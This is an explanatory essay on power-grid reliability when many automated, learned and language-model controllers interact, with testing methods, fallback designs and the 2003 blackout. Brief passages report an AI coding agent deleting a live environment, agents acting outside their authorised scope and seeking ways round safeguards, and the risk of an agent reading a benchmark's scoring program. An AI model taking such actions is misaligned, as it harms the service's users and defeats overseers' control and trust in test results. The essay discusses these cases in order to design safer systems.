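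On 10 July 2024, a lightning arrestor failed on a power line in Virginia, and about 1,500 megawatts of data-centre demand left the grid. The data centres had switched themselves to their own backup supplies, and the utility's equipment did not disconnect any of them. Each data centre's protection worked as its owner intended.

NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* explains how this happened. The damaged line had automatic reclosing, but the fault was permanent, so each attempt to reconnect the line caused another short circuit. The area had six faults in 82 seconds, each lasting 42 to 66 milliseconds. Each time, nearby voltage dropped to 25% to 40% of normal, and protection cleared the fault correctly.

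Controls at many of the data centres counted these dips. They typically moved a site to backup power after three dips within a minute and kept it there until someone reconnected it by hand. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first, when about 1,260 megawatts of demand left the grid and did not return for hours. Reclosing a line and switching away from an unreliable supply are both sensible, but nobody had coordinated the two schemes.

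The grid had too much generation for the demand that remained. Frequency rose from 60 to 60.047 cycles per second and took about four minutes to settle. Voltage reached 7% above normal, and operators disconnected capacitor banks, which supply reactive power, to bring it down. Nobody else lost service, but the event mattered because grid planners had prepared for the sudden loss of large generators, not for such a large loss of demand.

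A bigger event followed on 22 July 2026. PJM, which operates the grid in Virginia and much of the eastern United States, says that a single fault on a 230-kilovolt line led to the loss of about 3,800 megawatts of data-centre demand. In the preliminary figures, 2,970 megawatts dropped off first, which raised the voltage and caused another 1,099 megawatts to drop off. The second wave was 37% as large as the first, so *r* in the branching model was about 0.37 for that step. There was no third wave, and PJM restored the balance between generation and demand within nine minutes. The grid had no serious reliability problem.

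The second wave shows how self-protection can turn into a cascade, which is more likely when systems have similar designs. In Power Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, Shalin Savalia, an electrical engineer at AWS writing in a personal capacity, argues that the industry copied reference designs from one campus to another, so the campuses now disconnect together. He also says no individual setting was wrong, because a brief switch to batteries costs a data centre almost nothing, while losing its computers could cost a great deal.

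Self-supplied waterworks could create the same problem. A single plant that disconnects at the first sign of a grid disturbance has little effect on the grid. But if a supplier sold the same controller to 500 such plants, and each drew two megawatts, one voltage dip could remove 1,000 megawatts of demand.

### When many controllers respond to the same signal

Controllers can also interfere with one another while everything stays connected. Suppose a grid is 100 megawatts short, and a battery controller repeatedly measures the shortage and adds half of the missing power. The shortage falls to 50 megawatts, then 25, then 12.5. This controller would work well in a test on its own.

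If five batteries with the same controller respond at once to a shortage of 100 megawatts, and each adds 50, they add 250 in total and turn the shortage into a surplus of 150. Each then removes 75 megawatts, which produces a shortage of 225. The error grows by half at every step, although none of the controllers is faulty.

If *n* controllers each correct a fraction *k* of the same error at the same moment, each step multiplies the error by (1 − *nk*), so the error shrinks only if *nk* is between 0 and 2. With *k* at one-half, three controllers overshoot but settle, four keep the error swinging back and forth forever, and five make the swings grow. The output limits of real batteries would eventually stop the growth but not necessarily the swinging. Whether a controller is safe can therefore depend on how many others like it are connected, which testing a single unit would not reveal.

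#### RAND's simulation

*AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game* (Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues, 2025) studies how a mix of operators with and without AI might affect a grid. This working paper from RAND, a US research organisation, adapts a game that Wang and colleagues published in 2020.

The game has two kinds of player. Generators choose how much power to produce and want to keep their costs down. Load aggregators, which buy power for groups of customers, choose how much to consume and gain from consuming more. All of them pay a penalty when total production and consumption don't match. Social welfare in this game is the sum of all the players' costs and benefits, minus the penalty counted once.

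At each step, the simulation picks one operator at random to change its choice. Some operators lose communication and can't change anything. The chosen operator usually takes the option with the highest payoff but occasionally takes a worse one. The probability of choosing an option with payoff *u* is proportional to e^(*Tu*), so a higher *T* makes bad choices rarer.

The researchers gave some operators one advantage at a time:

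- a wider choice, covering every possible output or level of demand, while the others could consider only options close to their present one;
- more frequent turns;
- half the risk of losing communication;
- a higher value of *T*, and so fewer bad choices.

The game ran with one, three, six, ten and twelve AI-enabled operators of each kind, and with six of only one kind. Each setting had 50 runs of 1,000 steps.

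Only the wider choice caused instability. Welfare rose slowly and stayed near its maximum when there were few AI-enabled operators. As their number increased, welfare rose faster, but more runs then fell to a much worse level and stayed there. The paper is inconsistent about whether the system was still stable with six AI-enabled operators of each kind, so it doesn't establish a threshold.

The instability came from occasional bad choices. An operator with unrestricted options could make a very large mistake, and the next operator might be unable to correct it because it was the wrong kind, had too little range, or made another mistake. Operators restricted to small changes made only small mistakes, which others could correct, and they steadied the simulated grid. The model doesn't include any difficulty in understanding other operators' moves, although RAND's popular summary says that operators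 without AI struggled to make sense of them.

When the researchers limited AI-enabled operators to small changes as well, the runs became stable but settled at a lower level of welfare, near −970,000 on a scale where the best result is about zero. The stable runs with a few unrestricted operators averaged about −15,000, and the bad equilibrium was about −4.5 million. Tapia and colleagues suggest that a somewhat wider limit might give better results, but they did not test one.

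These results are weak evidence about real AI. The simulation used one algorithm and contained no trained AI system, so "AI-enabled" meant only that an operator had one of the four advantages. The simulation also did not fully reproduce the original model. The new version had a second, higher level of welfare that Wang and colleagues had not found, and runs could fall from it even before anyone introduced AI. Every operator in that baseline already had unrestricted choice, so the main result may reflect the benefit of restricting some operators more than the harm of adding AI. The model also leaves out overloaded lines and cascades, and the paper has not been formally peer reviewed. The paper still gives good reason to test mixed groups of controllers, including groups much larger than the first few customers would form.

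### Containing a cascade, and what it costs

#### Separation into islands

Disconnecting two grids can keep a cascade of failures from spreading between them. When the lines between Spain and France disconnected, the Iberian grid collapsed, but France lost only about seven megawatts of demand and one nuclear plant. There was no noticeable disturbance in the rest of Europe.

Small islands need more spare equipment. If ten towns each use the output of one generator, a network that connects them needs one spare to survive the loss of any one generator, or 11 generators in all. Ten separate islands would each need a spare, or 20 generators in all. A grid that separates only in an emergency needs fewer spares than permanent islands, but unless each island happens to have about as much generation as demand when it separates, it must cut off customers at once.

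Disconnecting from the grid can also harm users who stay connected. During a shortage, a waterworks that switches to its own generators helps the grid by reducing demand. When voltage is already too high, as in Spain, the same switch raises it further. The controller therefore needs separate rules for shortages and high voltage, not a single rule to disconnect whenever the grid looks abnormal.

The best response to a brief dip is often to stay connected, which engineers call riding through. This is easy for a waterworks with a storage tank because the pumps can stop for a few minutes without affecting customers. It is harder for a data centre. Savalia says that riding through would let disturbances reach further into the building, and that some sites would need new firmware or design changes that take years. US regulators have ordered NERC to write reliability standards for these loads, but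 PJM does not expect the requirements for riding through voltage and frequency disturbances until 2027.

#### Varied designs

If controllers have different software or settings, one mistaken assumption is less likely to affect them all. But owners then need more training, spare parts and testing, and they learn about each design more slowly. One failure-free year at thirty identical waterworks could demonstrate the ten-year reliability target, but if the waterworks were split equally among three designs, each design would need three failure-free years.

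The event in Virginia came from the interaction between two entirely different devices, the recloser and the data centres' counting scheme, so variety alone would not have prevented it. Utilities and large customers need to share their settings and test them together, which is why Savalia asks utilities to publish their reclosing sequences.

#### Limits on step size

In the battery example, limiting each controller to correcting a small part of the error prevents overshooting. Ten controllers that each correct a tenth of the error would together remove all of it in one step. But if nine of them lost communication, the remaining one would need 22 steps to reduce the error by 90%, which could be too slow.

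The limit also has to allow for emergencies. If the waterworks could change its demand by only 5% a minute, it would need 20 minutes to shed its whole load, but the Iberian grid collapsed in less than half a minute. Designers can set a strict limit for routine adjustments and a separate, simple rule for emergencies, but they have to test how many sites would apply the emergency rule at once.

#### Random delays

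Controllers that act one after another, each using a fresh measurement, don't overshoot. Five batteries taking turns would reduce the 100-megawatt shortage to about three megawatts. Random delays produce roughly this pattern without the batteries communicating. If 1,000 batteries spread their responses over a minute and the measurement updates every second, about 17 act on each reading instead of all 1,000.

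The delay slows the response, so this method suits slow adjustments and reconnection better than protection. After a blackout, a waterworks with a full tank could wait a random period of up to an hour before restarting its pumps on grid power, which would leave more power for customers with no storage. NERC recommends that agreements with large customers specify how quickly their demand may return.

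#### Counting shared software as one component

Grid operators could also limit how much equipment shares any one software version or protection setting. Under the N-1 rule, a thousand devices that disconnect at the same voltage should count as one component. If a grid can absorb a sudden change of 2,000 megawatts, no single version or setting should be able to disconnect more than that. The operator would need a register of who uses which version and settings, and suppliers might object to disclosing this. The limit would also have to cover different products that contain the same software, and owners may not know that their products share it.

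## How to test learned controllers and AI agents

A grid operator could use a register of shared software to work out how much equipment one software mistake could disconnect, but not how likely that mistake is. A learned controller has no written rules for engineers to read, so most of the evidence about it has to come from tests.

Suppose a supplier offers the waterworks a learned controller and an AI agent. The controller decides when to run the pumps and generators to save fuel. The agent is a language model that uses software tools to diagnose faults and change settings. The supplier quotes good scores for both on published benchmarks. The owner has to work out what those scores measure and which tests to run on site.

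### How a controller learns to run a grid

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and gradually favours those that earn a higher score. *Reinforcement Learning for Electricity Network Operation* (2020) explains that this trial and error can't take place on a real network, so researchers train grid controllers in simulators. Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues (2025), in *RL2Grid*, describe a benchmark that they developed with grid operators, including France's RTE. Each training run, or episode, has four elements:

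- The state is what the controller can observe, such as the output of each generator, the demand in each area and the load on each line.
- An action changes either the grid's layout, for example by opening a line, or the output of generators and batteries.
- The reward is a score for each five-minute step.
- The episode ends after a month, or earlier if the grid can't meet demand or part of it becomes cut off.

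The reward at each step is

R = αR_survive + βR_overload + ηR_cost

The first term rewards keeping the grid running, the second penalises overloaded and disconnected lines, and the third penalises expensive changes to generation. The designers choose the weights α, β and η. The algorithm tries to maximise the total reward after multiplying each reward *t* steps ahead by γ^t, where γ is usually slightly below 1. If γ is 0.99, a reward eight hours ahead counts for about 38% of an immediate one, and a reward a day ahead for about 6%. A waterworks controller trained this way might let the tank run low today even if that caused a shortage tomorrow.

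Changing a grid's layout costs little because it only requires operating a switch, but there are many possible changes. A substation with seven connected lines, generators and loads allows 55 different changes, and a substation in one of the larger simulated grids can have more than 65,000 configurations. Nobody has a practical way to find the best layout for a large grid, so operators hope that machine learning will help.

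#### The contests

In 2019, RTE launched a series of contests called Learning to Run a Power Network. The first used a 14-substation grid, and the winners used deep Q-learning, in which a neural network estimates the future reward of each possible action.

Later contests were harder. *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (2021) describes two tracks in the 2020 contest. In one, a simulated opponent disconnected heavily loaded lines at random times. The other tested controllers on mixes of generation absent from their training, with renewables supplying 10% to 30%. In 2021 the opponent attacked about once a day, at less predictable times, but never in several places at once, according to *Learning to run a power network with trust* (2021).

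The N-1 check simulates the loss of each line, which would take too much computing throughout a long run, so *Adversarial Training for a Continuous Robustness Control Problem in Power Systems* (2020) proposed training controllers against an opponent as a partial substitute. But surviving random failures doesn't show that a controller can survive the worst ones. *Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training* (2021) reported that even contest-winning controllers were vulnerable to a second program trained to look for damaging disturbances. Training against that program made the controllers more robust.

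#### Results on larger grids

RL2Grid has 39 main tasks, 32 that involve changing the grid's layout and seven that involve changing generation. Marchesini and colleagues tested widely used algorithms alone and with simple rules from operators' practice. Under one rule, the controller does nothing while every line is below 95% of its capacity. Under another, it also returns the grid to its original layout once the danger has passed. The table shows how much of the month the grid survived on average, using the best algorithm in each case and the easiest set of layout changes.

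| Simulated grid | Learned controller alone | With a simple rule |
|---|---|---|
| 14 substations, planned maintenance | 74% | 99% |
| 36 substations, maintenance and surprise line failures | 6% | 29% |
| 118 substations, maintenance | 15% | 19% |
| 118 substations, maintenance, surprise failures and batteries | 7% | 28% |

None of the learned controllers kept a larger grid running for nine days on average. These are baseline results from standard algorithms with at most 48 hours of training, so a specialised controller might do much better. But they show that success on a small grid is weak evidence that a controller can run a larger one.

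The 99% average survival could mean that every run ended about seven hours early, or that one run in 100 collapsed at the start and the others lasted the whole month. An owner should ask for the number of collapses and their causes, not just the average.

Marchesini and colleagues also trained controllers with penalties for breaking operating limits. On the 14-substation grid, these controllers performed poorly and overloaded lines more severely than controllers trained without the penalties. The researchers suspect that the limits made the task too hard for the algorithm to learn. Penalizing violations during training does not guarantee that the finished controller will respect the limits.

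The simulator also leaves out important parts of the job. It uses synthetic data and smaller networks than real grids, which can have thousands of connection points. It tests random line failures instead of every possible one. It disconnects a line after a short overload, whereas real operators do almost anything to prevent overheating.

### Language models that do grid engineering

Language models can produce plausible but false numbers, so designers usually have them call conventional engineering software for calculations. *GridMind* (Jin, Kim and Kwon, 2025) describes such a system, built at Argonne National Laboratory. One agent uses a solver to find the cheapest generator settings that stay within the grid's limits. Another simulates the loss of each line and ranks the most dangerous losses.

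All six language models tested got the first task right on a standard grid with 118 connection points in every run, but each had only five runs. On the second task, five models chose the same five lines and reported a worst overload of 137%. GPT-5 Mini chose four of those lines and one other, and reported 165%. The researchers had no reference answer for this task, so the majority could have been wrong.

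Calling a solver doesn't guarantee a sensible result either. In a sample run, the agent reported a solution in which generation was 373.6 megawatts short of the stated demand of 4,242 megawatts. It pointed out the discrepancy and suggested checking the demand figures, which would help an engineer. An unattended system would also need a rule that stops it from acting on such a result. *Grid-Mind* (2026), a separate system that studies new grid connections, constrains its language model with fixed safety rules and checks the model's answers against the output of its tools.

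#### Benchmarks with hidden answers

In *PowerAgentBench-SS*, Mylonas, Foti and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents could find the most damaging double failures on a small standard grid. Each agent could simulate the loss of up to 80 of the 1,035 possible pairs of lines or transformers, and then had to name the 20 worst.

GPT-5.5 found 30% of the 20 worst pairs on average, compared with 8% for random choice. A simple script that started with the most heavily loaded equipment found 52%. Command-R found 13% but usually failed to submit its report, which reduced its score to about 2%. The agents also had a tool for adjusting generation to make the failures less severe, but none of the language models used it.

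Mylonas and colleagues didn't model voltage or reactive power, so even a perfect score wouldn't measure an agent's ability to prevent a blackout driven by high voltage, like the one in Spain and Portugal. They did test whether the agents supported each claim with a simulation, which is useful because an unsupported "all clear" can be more dangerous than no answer.

Agents did better on two tasks in *PowerAgentBench-Dyn* (Zhang, Pomarico and colleagues, 2026). The first was to repair a computer model of a solar plant by changing only four control settings. Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6 succeeded in all ten runs, and the smaller Haiku 4.5 in nine. The second was to pick the three most dangerous of ten short circuits, simulate them and evaluate countermeasures. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded in all ten runs, Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 in nine each, Haiku 4.5 in seven and a small Qwen model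 in none. Haiku and Qwen failed mostly because they had trouble operating the simulator, not because they misjudged the short circuits.

*Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (Trashchenkov, 2026) tested AI agents on 41 compact tasks, and the strongest agents came close to a perfect score. The software around a model mattered almost as much as the model itself. GLM-4.6 averaged 0.78 out of 1 with one agent program and 0.44 with another. A supplier's benchmark score therefore applies to a particular combination of model, tools and instructions. Some wrong answers would have been dangerous on a real grid, including a fault current value that was a thousand times too small.

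*PowerBench* (2026) found that leading models did reasonably well when a task involved one device but struggled to analyse several together. Many failures happened after the agent had retrieved the evidence it needed, so access to more data would not have prevented them.

### Why capability is not reliability

A benchmark can show that an agent is able to do a task without showing that it will succeed every time. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimates how long a task a model can complete with a given probability, measured by the time a skilled person would need. It calls this the model's time horizon. For Claude Mythos Preview, METR's 2026 estimate was at least 16 hours at 50% success but about three hours at 80%. METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and it described its June 2026 figures for a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, as not robust.

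Even an 80% success rate would be far too low for the waterworks. It has about 17 unit failures a year, so a controller that mishandled one in five would stop the pumps three or four times a year, when the target is once in ten years.

METR fits a curve in which the odds of success fall steadily as tasks get longer. The model succeeds 50% of the time on 16-hour tasks and 80% of the time on three-hour tasks. Extending the curve to 99% success gives a task length of about four minutes. This extrapolation goes too far beyond the test data to be a forecast, and METR's tasks are mostly software work, not plant operation. But it suggests that a model can complete some very long tasks and still fail too often on short ones.

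Repeated trials show an agent's reliability better than a single score does. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time has only a 35% chance of completing ten tasks in a row, if its errors are independent. Even ten successes in ten trials, as in Zhang and colleagues' best results, are consistent with a failure rate of up to 26% at 95% confidence.

### Agents with access to live services

There is little public evidence about AI agents maintaining live services. The best-known case involves Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool. In February 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that an AWS service was interrupted for 13 hours in December 2025 after engineers let Kiro make changes. According to the newspaper's sources, the tool chose to delete and recreate the environment it was working on.

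Amazon blamed user error, specifically misconfigured access controls, and said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. It said the interruption was limited to one region in mainland China and affected only Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending. The company later required a second person to review access to live systems.

The two accounts differ on how much the AI mattered, but under either one, narrower permissions would have prevented the deletion. No one can calculate a failure rate from the incident without knowing how many changes such agents made safely.

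In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that some of their agents had acted outside their authorised scope. An agent pursuing a goal can look for ways around an obstacle and may find the one safeguard that doesn't work, so its failures can coincide with gaps in protection far more often than random, independent faults would.

### A test procedure for the waterworks

The owner should first freeze the versions of the model, its tools and its instructions. Zhang and colleagues note that updates to a hosted model can change an agent's actions even when the task stays the same. If the supplier later changes any of these, the staff should repeat the tests that the change could affect.

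| Test | Example at the waterworks |
|---|---|
| Emergencies the supplier has not seen | A generator fails during a fire while another pump is under repair |
| Wrong or missing sensor data | The tank-level reading freezes, arrives late or changes units |
| Changed layout | A crew closes a main, or a new hospital connects |
| Long runs | A simulated year with slow wear, seasonal demand and expiring licences |
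| Other controllers | The utility's voltage control responds to the same disturbance |
| Trial without control | The system records its decisions while operators run the plant |

#### Unseen emergencies

Developers can tune a system to a fixed set of tests, even unintentionally. Trashchenkov therefore publishes the program that generates test cases but keeps the random number that selects them secret. The waterworks could hire an independent engineer to do the same with fires, floods, fuel shortages and combinations of faults.

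If a system handled 300 test emergencies without a failure, the rule of three (three divided by the number of trials) would support a claim that it fails in no more than one emergency in 100. That claim would cover only emergencies like those in the test. If 290 were generator failures and ten were floods, the test would provide very little evidence about how the system handles floods.

An agent also must not have access to the answers during a test. Trashchenkov warns that an agent that can read the computer's files could find the scoring program and check its own work against it. Telling the agent not to look isn't enough, so testers should run it on a separate machine that doesn't hold the answers.

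#### Wrong data and changed layouts

Engineers should test controllers with believable wrong values as well as missing readings, because a believable wrong value can do more harm. *GridAnchor* (Bahi and Masrur, 2026) simulated errors including mistaken units, reversed signs, swapped locations, outdated messages and slowly drifting values. In the worst case, a unit or scale error in one agent's message pushed the voltage above its limit at seven points on the network, although every sensor was working.

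Changing the network's layout can also make earlier test results less relevant. When Bahi and Masrur moved their error detector to a different simulated network without retraining it, it performed worse than a version trained for that network. The waterworks should repeat its tests with each major pipe, pump and generator out of service, then with planned extensions to the network.

#### Long runs and other controllers

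Some faults appear only after weeks, such as a full disk, a slowly drifting sensor or an expired licence. Faster simulation won't expose the expired licence if the program reads the date from a clock running at normal speed, so testers should also move that clock forward.

The controller then needs to run alongside copies of itself and other equipment that responds to the same measurements. RAND's simulation suggested that a group of such controllers can become unstable even when a few work well. The tests should include different response delays and the sudden loss of communication with half the group.

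#### A trial without control

In the last test, the system receives live data and records what it would do, while operators keep control. This can reveal missing data, impossible commands and disagreements with experienced staff. An engineer should review each disagreement, since the operator may have been wrong.

A year of this trial would include only about 17 unit failures. Even if the controller handled all of them correctly, its true failure rate could still be about one in six. The trial also can't show what would have happened after a different decision. If the controller would have stopped a pump but the operator kept it running, the later readings reflect the operator's choice. Staff need to replay such cases in the simulator and then test a small number on the plant, with a full tank and someone ready to take over.

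### Limits outside the learned part

Tests can't cover every situation, so engineers also limit what a learned controller can do. In the simplex design, which Lui Sha described in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001), a complicated controller runs the equipment most of the time. A much simpler controller, which engineers can verify thoroughly, serves as a backup. A switch monitors the equipment and transfers control before it is too late for the backup to keep the equipment safe.

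How early the switch must act depends on how long the fallback takes to start. Suppose the town must always keep 20% of its tank for firefighting, the tank can lose 10% of its capacity per hour, and the fallback needs half an hour to get the pumps running. The switch must act before the level falls below 25%. If it checks the level only every 12 minutes, the level can fall another two percentage points between checks, so the limit becomes 27%.

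The learned controller can choose when to pump while the tank is above the 27% limit, and a fixed rule starts the pumps below it. The owner has to prove that the switch and the fallback work, but no longer has to prove that the learned controller never lets the tank run low. Someone also has to check the assumptions behind the limit, such as the fastest rate at which the tank can empty during a large fire.

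Google DeepMind used several such limits in a system that controlled cooling at Google's data centres. According to *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (2018), neural networks received readings from thousands of sensors every five minutes and predicted how possible actions would affect energy use. The system discarded actions in which it had low confidence. It then checked the chosen action against the operators' safety limits, and the data centre's local control system checked it again before carrying it out.

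The operators could switch from AI control to ordinary rules at any time, and the system did so automatically when necessary. DeepMind kept it within a narrower range than the equipment allowed, giving up some possible savings for reliability, but still reported average energy savings of about 30% after nine months. This is the developer's own account of a cooling system, so it is better evidence that strict limits can be practical than that the same design would be safe on a power grid.

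For an AI agent, the equivalent of a safety limit is a permission it can't change. The waterworks agent might read all the sensor records but have no password for the generator protection settings. It could propose a new setting, which a separate program would check for range and rate of change before a person approved it. An instruction not to change protection settings would be weaker, because the agent could still change them.

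### When the controller and its checker make the same mistake

A separate checker helps only if it can detect that the controller is wrong. Suppose the waterworks' tank sensor freezes at 60%. The learned controller leaves the pumps off because that reading indicates plenty of water. The simplex switch gets the same reading, so it doesn't start the fallback. The tank loses 10% of its capacity an hour, reaching the firefighting reserve after four hours and emptying after six, even though all the software has worked as designed.

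A checker can catch some bad readings by comparing them with others. If the pumps are off and customers are using water, the level should fall, so an unchanged reading is suspicious. Bahi and Masrur apply this idea to a chain of three learned agents that forecast demand and renewable output, estimate voltages, and control batteries and generation. Their checker compares the agents' messages with sensor readings and a simplified physical model of the grid. If it finds a mismatch, it can replace a value, rerun the later agents or correct the final command.

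In 16 days of simulated operation with deliberately inserted errors, agents without the GridAnchor checker carried out about 38 faulty actions per run. With GridAnchor they carried out none, and the voltage stayed within limits everywhere. Simpler error detectors performed almost as well when they used the same correction steps. A filter that adjusted unsafe commands without looking for the original error also prevented every voltage violation, but wasted 50 megawatt-hours of renewable energy, compared with 33 for GridAnchor.

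The checker did poorly on errors that left almost no trace. These included old messages that were consistent with one another and the forecaster's own errors about local demand, of which it flagged only 27%. Comparing the forecaster with several separately trained copies caught even fewer of the forecaster's errors, 19%, because models trained on the same data shared many errors. All these results come from simulations with a very small language model, so a larger model on a real network might fail in other ways.

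#### Independent programmers and shared errors

Programmers working separately can also make the same mistake. In a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson, students at two universities independently wrote 27 versions of one program. Most versions were very reliable, and six made no errors in a million tests. But on 1,255 of the test inputs, at least two versions failed together, roughly ten times as often as would be expected if their errors were independent.

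The programs could fail on the same case without sharing a faulty line of code, because programmers sometimes got it wrong for different reasons. Hiring a second supplier to write the waterworks' checker would therefore help less than multiplying the failure probabilities suggests, especially if both suppliers used the same incorrect plant drawing.

Trashchenkov found a recent example in his own benchmark. The scoring program was wrong about which fault sensors should detect a current. The program that produced the reference answers used the same code, so the two agreed and the benchmark's internal checks passed. He noticed the problem only when three AI agents all gave an answer that the scorer rejected, and a closer look showed that the agents were right. Agreement among agents doesn't prove that an answer is correct, however, because all three made the same mistake on another task.

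#### Giving the checker its own evidence

If the learned controller gives a harmful command in one emergency out of 1,000, and the checker independently misses one in 100 of those commands, a harmful command gets through in one emergency out of 100,000. But if one harmful command in 50 comes from a faulty reading that the controller and the checker both use, and the checker misses all of those, harmful commands get through about three times as often. Even a checker that caught every other harmful command would let one through in two emergencies out of 100,000.

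The waterworks could reduce this risk with a float switch, a mechanical device in the tank that starts the fallback directly when the water gets low. The switch should have its own wiring and a power supply that doesn't depend on the controller. An engineer who did not design the controller should work out the switch's height from the tank, not the controller's settings. To test the switch, staff can freeze the electronic reading at 60%, leave the pumps off and let the real level fall to the switch, with someone watching the tank and ready to start the pumps by hand.

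## What human supervisors can catch

Watching the tank during that test is easy because the level falls for hours, the gauge is in view, and everyone knows what is about to go wrong. On an ordinary day, a supervisor may have only seconds to respond, may see only what the controller reports, and has no particular reason to expect a fault. An owner who relies on supervisors to catch the controller's mistakes needs to know how often they can do so under those conditions.

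### How much time a person has

People can prevent harm only if they have time to notice the problem, understand it, act, and wait for the action to take effect. The Iberian grid collapsed 27 seconds after the Granada failure, which left too little time for all of this. When events move that fast, people can only set limits beforehand and review what happened afterwards.

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, a paper about people who supervise automated industrial plants, makes a similar distinction based on how quickly a failure develops. If it develops within a few seconds, the plant needs a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. If that is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she says, the plant should not be built. Operators can shut a plant down by hand if it can run safely for several minutes while they work out what is happening. For failures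 that develop at speeds in between, they can sometimes gain time with responses they have practised until they can perform them without thinking.

The waterworks tank gives supervisors hours to respond, but a late alarm can leave them too little time. Suppose the tank is losing 10% of its capacity an hour, and the fixed rule described earlier starts the pumps at 27%. An on-call engineer takes ten minutes to answer and another half hour to understand the situation. That half hour is realistic, since Bainbridge notes that operators of manually controlled plants may arrive 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for what the process is doing. If the alarm sounds at 30%, the pumps start 18 minutes later, before the engineer is ready to decide. To allow the full 40 minutes, the alarm would have to sound at about 34%.

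Human supervisors can approve an action before it starts, veto it while it is under way, or review it afterwards. These forms of supervision differ most when nobody responds, because an action that needs approval does not start, whereas one subject only to a veto or later review goes ahead.

| Form of supervision | If nobody responds | Example at the waterworks |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before action | Nothing changes | Cutting off a district's water, changing protection settings |
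| Veto during action | The action continues | A pumping schedule that takes hours to drain or fill the tank |
| Later review | The action is already complete | Disconnecting a short circuit, switching generators |

Requiring approval is safe only if waiting is safe. In a severe shortage, a controller that waits for permission to cut off one district might lose pressure across the whole town, so the owner has to decide in advance what it should do if nobody answers by a deadline. A veto is useful only if someone sees the action start and can still reverse it. A two-second switchover ends before anyone can veto it, so staff can only review it afterward. Although a review can't undo harm, it can help staff prevent a repeat, and with about 17 generator failures a year, they have time to examine every switchover thoroughly.

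### The blackout of 14 August 2003

The blackout that struck the northeastern United States and Ontario on 14 August 2003 affected an area with about 50 million people and 61,800 megawatts of demand, according to the official inquiry, the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14, 2003 Blackout in the United States and Canada*. It began in the territory of FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility. FirstEnergy's operators had about an hour in which they might have prevented the blackout, but they didn't know they needed to act.

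Shortly after 14:14, the alarm program in FirstEnergy's control room stalled while processing an event. It gave no sign that it had stopped, and nothing else in the room was designed to report the failure.

| Time | On the grid | In the control room |
|---|---|---|
| 14:14 | Voltages are low, but FirstEnergy's main lines are working | The alarms stop and nobody notices |
| 14:27 | A main line touches a tree, disconnects and reconnects | No alarm sounds. A neighbouring utility telephones at 14:32 to ask about the line, but the operators have no record of the event |
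| 15:05 | FirstEnergy loses a main line | No alarm |
| 15:32 | It loses another | No alarm |
| 15:41 | It loses a third | At 15:42 an operator tells the computer staff that nothing seems to be updating |
| 16:06 | The last main route from eastern Ohio disconnects | Operators have not cut any demand |

On the day of the 2003 Northeast blackout, grid operators worked without alarms for 88 minutes before one of them reported a problem. NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) gives the delay as more than 90 minutes. The grid began to break apart within about six minutes of a transmission line failure at 16:06.

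The task force concluded that cutting 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before 16:06 could have averted the wider blackout. At 15:42 the operators had 24 minutes left to do this. But FirstEnergy could disconnect few customers remotely and usually had to send people out to do it, so even a prompt decision might have come too late.

The control room's other equipment was still collecting valid measurements and sending them to neighbouring grid operators. People outside FirstEnergy could therefore see parts of the problem, and several telephoned. FirstEnergy's operators trusted their own screens over the calls because they wrongly took the absence of alarms as evidence that the grid was healthy.

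The computer staff made a similar mistake. The main alarm computer failed at 14:41 and its backup at 14:54, partly because the stalled alarm program had moved from one to the other. Automatic messages alerted the computer staff, who didn't tell the operators. At 15:08 the staff restarted the main computer, saw that all the expected programs were running, and assumed they had fixed the problem, but the alarm program was still frozen.

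MISO, which oversaw reliability in the area, could not make up for this because its software for predicting overloads was effectively out of use for most of the afternoon. An analyst had switched off the software's automatic schedule to correct an error and forgot to switch it back on before going to lunch.

The blackout shows what can happen when supervisors depend on the supervised system's own reports. It doesn't show that an autonomous controller would have done worse, because people ran this grid and overgrown trees caused the three line failures between 15:05 and 15:41. Relying on the system's own reports is riskier at the waterworks if the same controller runs the pumps and reports on them, because one fault could stop both the pumps and the warning.

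A regular test alarm would reduce this risk. If FirstEnergy's system had sent one every ten minutes, and a separate timer had sounded a buzzer when one failed to arrive, operators would have known about the fault by about 14:24, 41 minutes before they lost the first of the three lines. The test signal has to travel from an instrument to the operator's screen, because checking only that the alarm program was running would have given the same false reassurance that the computer staff received at 15:08.

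### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge argued that automation can make the operator's job harder. Her reasoning runs as follows:

1. Designers automate the tasks they know how to specify. Operators keep whatever is left, mainly watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.
2. People are bad at watching for rare events. Even a highly motivated person can't keep effective visual attention on a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour.
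3. An alarm therefore has to do the watching. But someone must notice if the alarm fails, and operators don't closely monitor equipment that has worked well for a long time.
4. Designers use a computer because it can consider more factors, more quickly, than a person. An operator can't check such decisions in real time, and can only judge whether they seem acceptable.
5. Taking over requires a detailed picture of the plant's current state, which people build up by controlling it, and skills that fade without use.
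6. Operators have to take over when something is wrong, so they need more skill than usual at the moment when they are least prepared.

In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge concludes that automation gives operators a task that only someone already controlling the plant can do. The most successful systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get the least practice.

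FirstEnergy's experience closely fits the point about alarms. The point about checking decisions is less general, because checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. Anyone at the waterworks could see that a proposed pumping schedule would use up the firefighting reserve, even though nobody there could work out the cheapest schedule in their head. The half-hour limit comes from experiments on continuous watching, so it applies more to someone who watches a screen all night than to someone who reviews ten proposals a day.

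Some evidence Bainbridge cites also suggests that the right amount of help depends on how busy the operator is. In one study, computer assistance made overall performance worse because people still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer. In another, people did better by hand when they had only one thing to control, but better with an autopilot in a complex cockpit simulator. Asking a supervisor to repeat all the controller's work therefore risks losing the controller's benefit.

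### What experiments have found

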